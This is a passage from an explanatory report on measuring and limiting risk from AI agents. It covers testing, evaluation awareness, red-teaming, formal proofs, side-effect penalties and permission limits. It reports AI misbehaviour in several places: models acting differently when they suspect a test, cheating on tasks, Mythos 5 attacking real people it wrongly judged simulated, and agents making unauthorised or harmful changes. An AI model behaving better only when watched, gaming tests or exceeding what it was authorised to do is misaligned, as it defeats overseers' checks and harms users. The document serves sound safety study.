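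*Adversarial risk analysis* takes the second approach. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua have the defender describe the attacker's decision from his point of view, including what success is worth to him, how likely he thinks it is, and what he expects her to do. She does not know these things, so she assigns probabilities to a range of possible values for each. A computer then draws one value for each, works out the best action for an attacker with those beliefs and goals, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which attacking is best is her estimate of the probability of an attack.

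In their example, a government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. Marshals would cut a hijacker's chance of success from 80% to 10%. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces one class of terrorist and a 20% chance that it faces another, whose reasoning it knows less about. The simulation gives an 84% chance that the first class would attack and a 39% chance that the second would, for an overall probability of about 75%. Using marshals then has an expected value of 74.0 to the government, compared with 45.9 for not using them. The 75% depends on guesses about the terrorists, but those guesses could be quite wrong without changing the decision, because on the government's other figures marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attack is above about 31%.

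The attacker's choice depends on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming that each side's beliefs and goals are common knowledge, or at least that both sides agree on how likely the possibilities are. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic when opponents try to conceal their beliefs and goals. Instead, they model each level of reasoning until the defender has no more information to add, use a neutral distribution for the next level, and check whether changing that distribution would alter the recommendation.

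Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several of these approaches to screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that judging the probabilities of an attacker's choices was complex, especially because the attacker adapts to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis helped break this judgement into parts and showed explicitly how the risk shifts when the defender changes something.

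The server company could do a simple version of this. If *q* is the probability that its agent is an opponent, and the agent gets one attempt, the chance that it destroys the records is *q* × (*k* + (1 − *k*)/5). The engineers can investigate *k*, for example by checking whether the agent has had access to the monitor's code. *q* is much harder to estimate, because the company has no long record of comparable agents to count.

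People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm, still put numbers on the risk from AI opponents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains part of such a case for a fictional company, RobotCorp. The company has to show that the probability of harm without human malice is below 1 in 20,000, with at most 1 in 40,000 each from mistakes and from scheming by the AI. It might show that the risk from mistakes is low enough partly by counting failures over many trials, but for scheming it would need an argument about the AI's goals, knowledge or abilities.

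### Between the average and the worst

A designer who cannot settle on one set of probabilities may still be able to rule some out. Kuhn and colleagues survey methods that use a set of plausible probability distributions, find the expected loss under the worst distribution in the set, and choose the defence that makes this as small as possible:

> minimise over *d*: the maximum, over all distributions *P* in the set, of the expected loss under *P*

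If the set contains only one distribution, this is the same as minimising the expected loss. If it contains every possible distribution, it includes the one in which the most damaging method is certain, so the designer must plan for the pure worst case. The last column of the table above applies this criterion to the attacker's three possible states of knowledge, and it favours splitting the defence. Brown and Cox recommend the same criterion for a defender who does not know what research the attacker can do.

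Choosing the set is the difficult part. One option that Kuhn and colleagues describe is to include every distribution within a certain distance of the observed data and shrink the set as more data arrive. This makes sense for an indifferent agent that keeps doing the same kind of work, but it is risky with a possible opponent, which could behave well while the company collects data. The company would do better to base the set on what the agent could know. For instance, if the engineers can show that *k* is no higher than 0.25, an opponent with one attempt has at most a 40% chance of success. If they can show nothing about *k*, they have to plan as if the opponent is certain to succeed.

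A designer can also assume the worst about an opponent's choices while still averaging over luck. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* criticised a 2006 assessment for modelling terrorists' decisions as random events. One alternative it proposes assumes that the attacker sees the defences and chooses the attack with the highest expected damage, though chance still determines how well that attack goes. The report calls this very conservative for the defender and says that good management requires it. Brown helped write the appendix that develops the model, so the report is not independent support for his later article with Cox.

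*Conditional value-at-risk*, another compromise, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. It is useful when typical months are a poor guide to terrible ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when rare failures can be extremely severe, alignment researchers should bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes instead of reporting average performance.

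With the indifferent maintenance agent and no check, the company expects 0.5 disasters in an average month, but about 2.3 in the worst 5% of months. The check that blocks four methods reduces the average by four-fifths, to 0.1, but the figure for the worst months by only about half, to 1.1. A company that could survive one disaster in a month but not two or three would care more about the worst months. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also considers a weighted average of the two figures, for decision makers who care about both.

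However, averaging the worst outcomes gives little protection against an opponent. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains that this measure is closely connected to planning for a set of probability distributions. When the measure averages the worst 5% of outcomes, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as originally estimated. On a single job, the indifferent agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using the unblocked method. The set therefore allows for a chance of up to 1 in 5,000, but an opponent that knows the method is unblocked can raise the chance to 1.

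Minimising the expected loss is suitable when the company has good reason to think its agent is indifferent, can measure how often things go wrong, and could absorb the losses. If a single bad month could ruin the company, it should also look at the average of the worst months. If the agent may be an opponent but the engineers can limit what it knows, they should plan for the worst expected loss within those limits. Planning for the pure worst case is justified when an opponent probably knows the defences, a single success would be irreversible, and the dangerous methods are few enough to block them all. The company has only five such methods to block, but its engineers would have to find them first.

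## What testing can show about each kind of failure

The company's engineers cannot block five destructive methods they have not found, but they can run the agent on practice jobs and count how often it destroys records. If it never does, they will want to know how low a failure rate they can claim.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent has the same probability *p* of destroying records on every job, whatever happened on earlier jobs. The chance that it completes *N* jobs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*N*. A high *p* makes a long clean run very unlikely, so the engineers can look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

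> (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

> *p* ≈ 3/*N*

By the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in *N* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. The indifferent agent that picks evenly among 100,000 methods fails on 5 jobs in 100,000. To show that an agent does better than this, the engineers need 3 ÷ 0.00005 = 60,000 clean trials, which is six months of the company's normal work. If the agent fails once, they need about 95,000 trials in total.

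The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 5 in 100,000 would have a 5% chance of passing all 60,000 trials. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's failure rate is lower, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

A rate of 5 in 100,000 would still leave the company with a 39% chance of losing records in any month. The amount of testing needed to support a claim grows quickly as the claimed rate gets lower.

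| Chance of a disaster in a month of 10,000 jobs | Failure rate per job | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 jobs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 5 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 6 months |
| 10% | 1.05 in 100,000 | about 285,000 | 2.4 years |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 years |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 250 years |

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear reactors faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

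Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement can also take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard. The 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear, because the bugs that remain near the end are the ones that testing hardly ever triggers.

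Littlewood and Strigini (1993) agreed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that it is often harder to demonstrate that software is very reliable than to build it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, even though it recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

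An AI agent is easier to test than a flight computer in one respect. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They thought this would rarely help, because the systems they had in mind handle many inputs a second. But the server company could run thousands of copies of its agent on simulated servers and might get through 3 million jobs fairly quickly. The result would depend on how closely the simulated jobs resembled the real ones.

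### When the tests differ from the work

All these figures assume that the test jobs come from the same mix as the real jobs. This assumption fails if the work changes after the test, or if the agent behaves differently on jobs that look like tests.

Suppose that 1% of the 60,000 practice jobs involved moving files from an old machine to a new one. The agent did all 600 without harm, so the rule of three puts its failure rate on such moves below 1 in 200. The company then replaces its old machines, and file moves become half of the month's 10,000 jobs. The test results are consistent with as many as 25 disasters that month, even though the agent has not changed. The engineers can reduce this problem by counting trials separately for each type of job and testing again when the mix changes.

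An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to deal with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*.

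A model may correctly note that its surroundings look artificial and still do what it would have done anyway, so suspicion alone does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently.

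Some newer models do seem to act on the knowledge that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task on which they tended to cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line might also have reminded the model to behave well, just as mentioning a reviewer can remind a model of a rule.

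A developer therefore needs to measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, as well as how common that suspicion is. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has mostly measured how common it is. The company's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, but cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

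An agent that believes its servers are simulated may take less care with them than with real ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during an AISI evaluation. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

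Good behaviour in a test deserves less trust when the model may have recognised the test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this setting, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or recognition of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

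The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much an agent's suspicion could weaken the server company's test evidence. Suppose the agent suspects a test in 96% of its trials and never destroys anything in those trials. Then only 2,400 of the 60,000 clean trials are evidence of how it acts when it believes a job is real, and they support a failure rate below 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 20,000. If the agent is waiting for one particular opportunity, even this weaker bound means little, because there is no steady rate to estimate.

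The engineers could make the tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real past jobs on a copy of the servers. With access to the model's internals, they could also adjust its activations during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this technique to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the technique can work on a model built for the purpose, where the researchers already knew what behaviour they were trying to bring out.

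### Failures too rare for the test to catch

Even a perfectly representative test can miss an important failure, because the AI will be used far more after the test than during it. An AI that fails once in 10 million uses has a 0.6% chance of failing at least once in 60,000 trials. At a billion uses a day, it will fail about 100 times a day, even if no one is trying to make it fail.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will respond to that query with the harmful behaviour. They either run the same query many times or, for one specific answer, calculate the probability the model assigns to it. A query that the model refuses 999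 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

Next, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs such as floods, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. They assume the pattern called Gumbel. If they are right, then among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the number of queries they expect in real use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

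For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the line is straight, the number of zeros will halve again with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 1 in 100 for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 1 in 10 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

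The riskiest single query is not the only concern, because many small risks can add up. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the elicitation probabilities of the queries in real use, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

Tests of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, it was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. But the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method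 that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, along with multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no instructions in the small sample had made that choice the likelier one. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions also may not match what it does as an agent.

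The method seems useful to a developer if the model is indifferent and future use will resemble past use. The server company, for instance, could repeat each practice job many times and look for jobs on which the agent came close to using a destructive command. However, Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over no more than a thousandfold increase in queries, and assumed that queries in use came from the same distribution as those in the test. They did not cover people who adapt their queries to the model. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would also defeat the method, because its elicitation probabilities in the test would be misleadingly low, and so would the forecast based on them.

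### Searching for the failure

A *red team* tries to make a system or its safeguards fail, so that the system's owners can find weaknesses before deploying it. Its members test whatever seems most likely to break, as an opponent would, rather than a sample of ordinary tasks.

Red teams need to search for gaps at least as well as the opponent, so developers often give them advantages. A red team may have two weeks, while an AI agent may work on the company's servers for years. If the engineers show the red team which commands the monitor blocks, the test covers an opponent that already knows where the gaps are, and the company does not have to rely on keeping the monitor's coverage secret.

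Extra knowledge can help a search find many more flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 known bugs in older versions of open-source software. Each bug broke a rule that the program should have followed. The model's code reviews found 11 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and 20 when the researchers supplied them. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs, found none without the rules and one with them.

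The model's skill at finding bugs also mattered. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Mythos 5.2 had an unfair advantage, since it could recall most of the bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing the code, while the other two recalled none. But the models ranked the same on the nine bugs that none of them recalled, of which Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. A company that relied on Sonnet 4.5 would have had a nearly clean report on software containing at least 21 bugs. The experiment also turned up 316 other bugs, 127 of which Anthropic believed the maintainers did not know about.

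A failed search for weaknesses shows that a particular team, with the knowledge and tools it had, did not find one in the time available. This is worth knowing if the opponent is no better equipped. Testers can also report their results as the effort needed to break in. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's red team needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

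Red-teaming does not yield a failure rate. Suppose the company's red team tries 200 unusual ways of doing a maintenance job, and three of them destroy the records. The 1.5% success rate reflects how well the team chose its attempts. It could be far higher than the rate at which an indifferent agent would destroy records, and a better team would raise it without making the agent more dangerous. For the same reason, if none of the 200 attempts had destroyed the records, that would not show that the failure rate is below 3 in 200, because the rule of three requires trials that are representative of real use.

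Jones and colleagues object to relying on this kind of search because it can find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place or stopping too soon. Finding very rare failures is much less of a problem if the AI is an opponent, since it may be looking for them too. Missed failures are a problem whether the AI is an opponent or only prone to accidents.

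### Proving that a failure cannot happen

A *formal proof* shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. If the proof is sound, no search will find an input in that set for which the property fails, and there is no need to estimate how often an agent would cause such a failure.

Programmers have used formal proofs to keep out skilled attackers. According to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded software built this way into a helicopter's flight computer in about 2015 and invited expert hackers to break in. The hackers failed despite repeated attempts, although experienced hackers with direct access to a system nearly always succeed.

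Until recently, writing such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs covering 123 open-source software libraries. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), an article by the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, describes how Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements. Claude then proved that 239 entry points, where other code can call a library, would not lead to a crash under stated conditions. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning or read every line.

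The work also exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Random testing would be very unlikely to produce that combination, but an attacker who had read the code could do so on purpose. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected software.

Anthropic stressed that the libraries were not error-free. Each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into it, and all the proofs concern programs that run one sequence of instructions at a time, compiled for a particular type of processor, in a model of the Linux operating system. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. Even if the designers of the prepayment electricity meters had proved that nobody could alter the value stored on a token, the fraud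 with the tariff code would still have worked.

Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, a report on companies that use AI to verify software, that people have to write down how an application should behave before an AI can prove that it does. Even then, the application's designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people start using it.

The proof may also describe something slightly different from the software that runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular language model produced a particular reply. The system exists as a research paper, a protocol with formal proofs, and working code. Anthropic does not promise that the three match, and somebody has to compare the formal statements by hand. The proof checker could also contain errors, though this is probably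 less likely. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the proof checker Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its core in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

For the server company, the most promising things to prove are properties of the software around the agent, because it is hard to see how anyone could yet write an exact definition of "does no harm" for the agent itself. The engineers might prove, for example, that the database refuses every deletion command from the agent's account. This proof would hold against both the indifferent agent and the opposing one, because it covers every command that either could send. It would not stop an agent from overwriting the records with zeros or erasing the key needed to decrypt them. The engineers would have to anticipate each of these possibilities,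 or find a general way to require that the agent change only what its job requires.

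## Penalties and limits on side effects

Since at least 2016, researchers have looked for a general way to make an agent change only what its job requires. This is difficult because an agent's objective gives it no reason to spare anything the objective leaves out. Suppose the maintenance agent earns a point for each gigabyte of disk space it frees and loses 0.01 points for each command it runs. It can free 400 gigabytes by deleting the customer archive with one command, which scores 399.99, or by deleting temporary files with 40 commands, which scores 399.60. The agent will delete the archive because that scores 0.39 points more, and a much smaller difference would lead to the same choice.

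The engineers could take points away for deleting the archive. But they would also have to do this for the backups, the encryption keys, the access settings and everything else the agent might damage, and anything they forgot would still count for nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, relate this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. Their alternative is a single *impact penalty* that covers changes nobody listed:

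> total reward = task reward − β × *d*(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is a state of the world that the designer compares with the actual one, such as the state before the agent started. The function *d* measures the difference between the two, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Because side effects are penalized rather than banned, an agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, which earns a large reward, but it will not break a vase to save a few seconds.

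### Three ways to measure a side effect

The simplest choice for *d* is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, but this ignores the size of the damage. If a job requires one irreversible step, such as breaking an egg, the agent incurs the full penalty by taking that step and no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

A room of six squares, in two rows of three, can show how three better measures work. The agent starts in the top left square and wants to reach the top right. A vase stands on the square between them and breaks if the agent steps there. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. Without a penalty for side effects, it breaks the vase, because walking through it scores 8 and taking the four-step detour scores 6.

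*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

> *d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(actual, *s*), 0)

In the simplest version, *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it cannot. The room has 11 states, five with the vase whole and six with it broken. The agent can reach all 11 while the vase is whole but only six once it is broken, so *d* is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour has a penalty of zero. If the agent incurs the penalty once, at the end of the job, it will go around the vase whenever β is above 4.4.

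Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*. This measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals:

> *d* = average over auxiliary goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(state, action) − *Q*ᵢ(state, do nothing)|

Here *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal *i* after taking the action. Suppose the agent has two auxiliary goals, to stand in the bottom middle square with the vase whole and to stand where the vase was. Each is worth 1 on arrival and 1% less for every step the agent is away from it. At the start, they are worth 0.98 and 0.99. Stepping on the vase changes these values to 0 and 1, an average change of about 0.50. The average changes over the four steps of the detour add up to 0.04, so the agent will take the detour if β is above about 4.3.

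The measure counts gains as well as losses, so even harmless movement is penalized. If the auxiliary goals lost 10% of their value per step, the penalty would be 0.37 for the detour and about 0.5 for breaking the vase, and β would have to be about 15. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments. More surprisingly, they also found that the auxiliary goals could be random. In one of their test worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect, probably because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

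The *future-task method* comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. It assumes that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do another job in the same place later. The agent therefore earns a bonus for what it could still do:

> bonus = β × average over possible future tasks of γ^(steps needed)

The discount γ is slightly below 1, and a task that has become impossible adds nothing to the bonus. If each of the room's 11 states is a possible future task, the bonus is nearly β if the vase is intact and about 0.55β if it is broken. The agent again takes the detour when β is above roughly 4.4. This matches the result for relative reachability because the full version of the method creates the same incentives in a world without chance events.

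### How a baseline can go wrong

All three methods need a baseline, and a bad one can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) showed this in two small environments built around a conveyor belt.

In one, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to its goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts as a change to the world, and an agent using relative reachability or attainable utility takes the dish off the belt to prevent that change. This agent scored 0 on a scale where 0 is the undesired behaviour and 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A maintenance agent with this baseline might restore an account that a customer had just chosen to delete.

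One remedy is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in the other environment, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Agents using the discounted form of relative reachability scored 0 here, compared with 0.98 for an agent without a penalty. The equivalent on a server would be an agent that copies files from a failing disk, collects its reward and then deletes the copies.

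Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once, when it makes a change, and has no reason to undo the change later. This method passed both conveyor belt tests, but it can miss delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already certain to break by the next step, so the breakage becomes part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate the future after the action and after doing nothing, then compare the two.

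Even this leaves a gap, as Krakovna and colleagues (2020) showed. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by shutting the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that runs from the start of the job.

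Shutting the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did, but shutting the door removes a side effect, while putting the vase back defeats the purpose of the task. Distance from a baseline does not capture that difference. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of an agent driving a car, which might conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel.

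### Early results

The future-task method did well in small worlds where researchers could do its calculations exactly. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent with no penalty and an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state both left the two boxes stuck against walls. The future-task agent left neither stuck. When Krakovna and colleagues (2020) replaced the exact calculation with a neural network's estimate, the average rose to 0.53 stuck boxes. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the agent using the estimate left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck, compared with three for an agent without a penalty.

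Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test such methods in a harder setting. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so one move can set off changes far away. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns earn no points, and the side-effect score measures how much they differ from what they would have been without the agent. Agents trained in the ordinary way completed the tasks but tended to cause large side effects.

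Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with just one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
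| Build patterns, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells grow at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These were good results for 2020, though the test levels were the same ones the agents had trained on. The agent became more cautious at five times the standard penalty weight and stopped moving altogether at higher weights. A cruder penalty for every changed cell led to fewer side effects in two of the tasks, but where cells grew at random, an agent with that penalty usually earned nothing.

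These methods are hard to apply directly to a company's servers. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every possible state with every other, and SafeLife already has billions of states. The designer would also need a model to predict what the servers would look like if the agent did nothing.

### Side effects of today's agents

Three studies from 2026 suggest that language-model agents with no penalty on side effects often will not leave the archive alone, even though people mostly instruct them in plain language and the models have learned from a great deal of human writing about what people value.

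*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change an agent made with a list of changes the user had authorised. Eleven models completed 89.2% of the tasks, but they made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, and four of the models also added a comment to an internal ticket.

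The models did worst when the request was ambiguous. A user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The instructions required the models to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. On the other kinds of trap, the rate of unauthorised changes averaged 8.4%.

The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 86% of the tasks, to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, which completed 91%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both completed about 88%, yet their rates were 23.9% and 7.5%. A company that chose an agent by completion rate alone would miss these differences. Caution can also lead to unnecessary questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question instead of acting on 17.3% of the tasks where the request was clear, more often than any other model.

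An unauthorised change is not always harmful, and people sometimes disagree about what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28. They agreed with the program on 72 of the remaining 78. If only changes visible to outsiders count, the overall rate falls by half, to 7.6%.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, looked for more serious damage by coding agents. They had one model make small changes to each ordinary programming task until another model completed it correctly but also caused a specific harm. For example, a user asks for a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent prevents duplicates by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

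Chen and colleagues selected the best 150 of these tasks and gave them to four newer agents that had played no part in building the benchmark. The agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, 58.2% while causing the specified harm and 37.0% safely. These figures do not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because each task was included for having already led one agent to do harm. Human reviewers also judged four of a sample of 25 tasks to be flawed. The results do show that stronger models often repeat the harmful shortcuts of weaker ones.

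*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar search to agents that operate a desktop computer. In one case, the user wanted a restricted account for remote access, but the agent turned on password login for the entire system, making every account easier to attack. The search brought out harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of its starting scenarios about operating systems and 60.8% of those involving several applications. Harm was more likely when requests left out a necessary restriction or gave the agent too much freedom to decide how to proceed.

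Jones, Zhang and colleagues excluded simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", and counted only harms that the agent appeared to plan in its written reasoning. Better accuracy alone would therefore not prevent these harms. In all three studies the requests were harmless and nobody gave the agents a hidden aim, so indifference or recklessness is enough to explain the results. But ruling out opposition would require varying how closely the agents were watched, which none of the studies did.

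### Permissions, confirmation and warning labels

The limits companies can use now are much simpler than an impact penalty. One is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. A maintenance agent that clears temporary files needs no permission to delete anything in the archive. This works without a general definition of a side effect, but somebody still has to decide which permissions each job needs, and some jobs need dangerous ones.

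For those jobs, the agent can ask a person for confirmation before taking an irreversible action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested this by adding an instruction to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, the instruction reduced the rate of unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share of tasks completed also fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. An instruction to list all planned changes first reduced task completion less, but clearly helped only one of the three models.

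These were only instructions, which a model can ignore. Software that refuses to run an irreversible command without approval would be more reliable, provided people read what they approve. If one maintenance job in a hundred needed such a command, staff would have to review 100 requests a month. If every job needed one, they would have 10,000 and would probably start approving them without reading them. The company could reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for 30 days where the agent cannot reach them.

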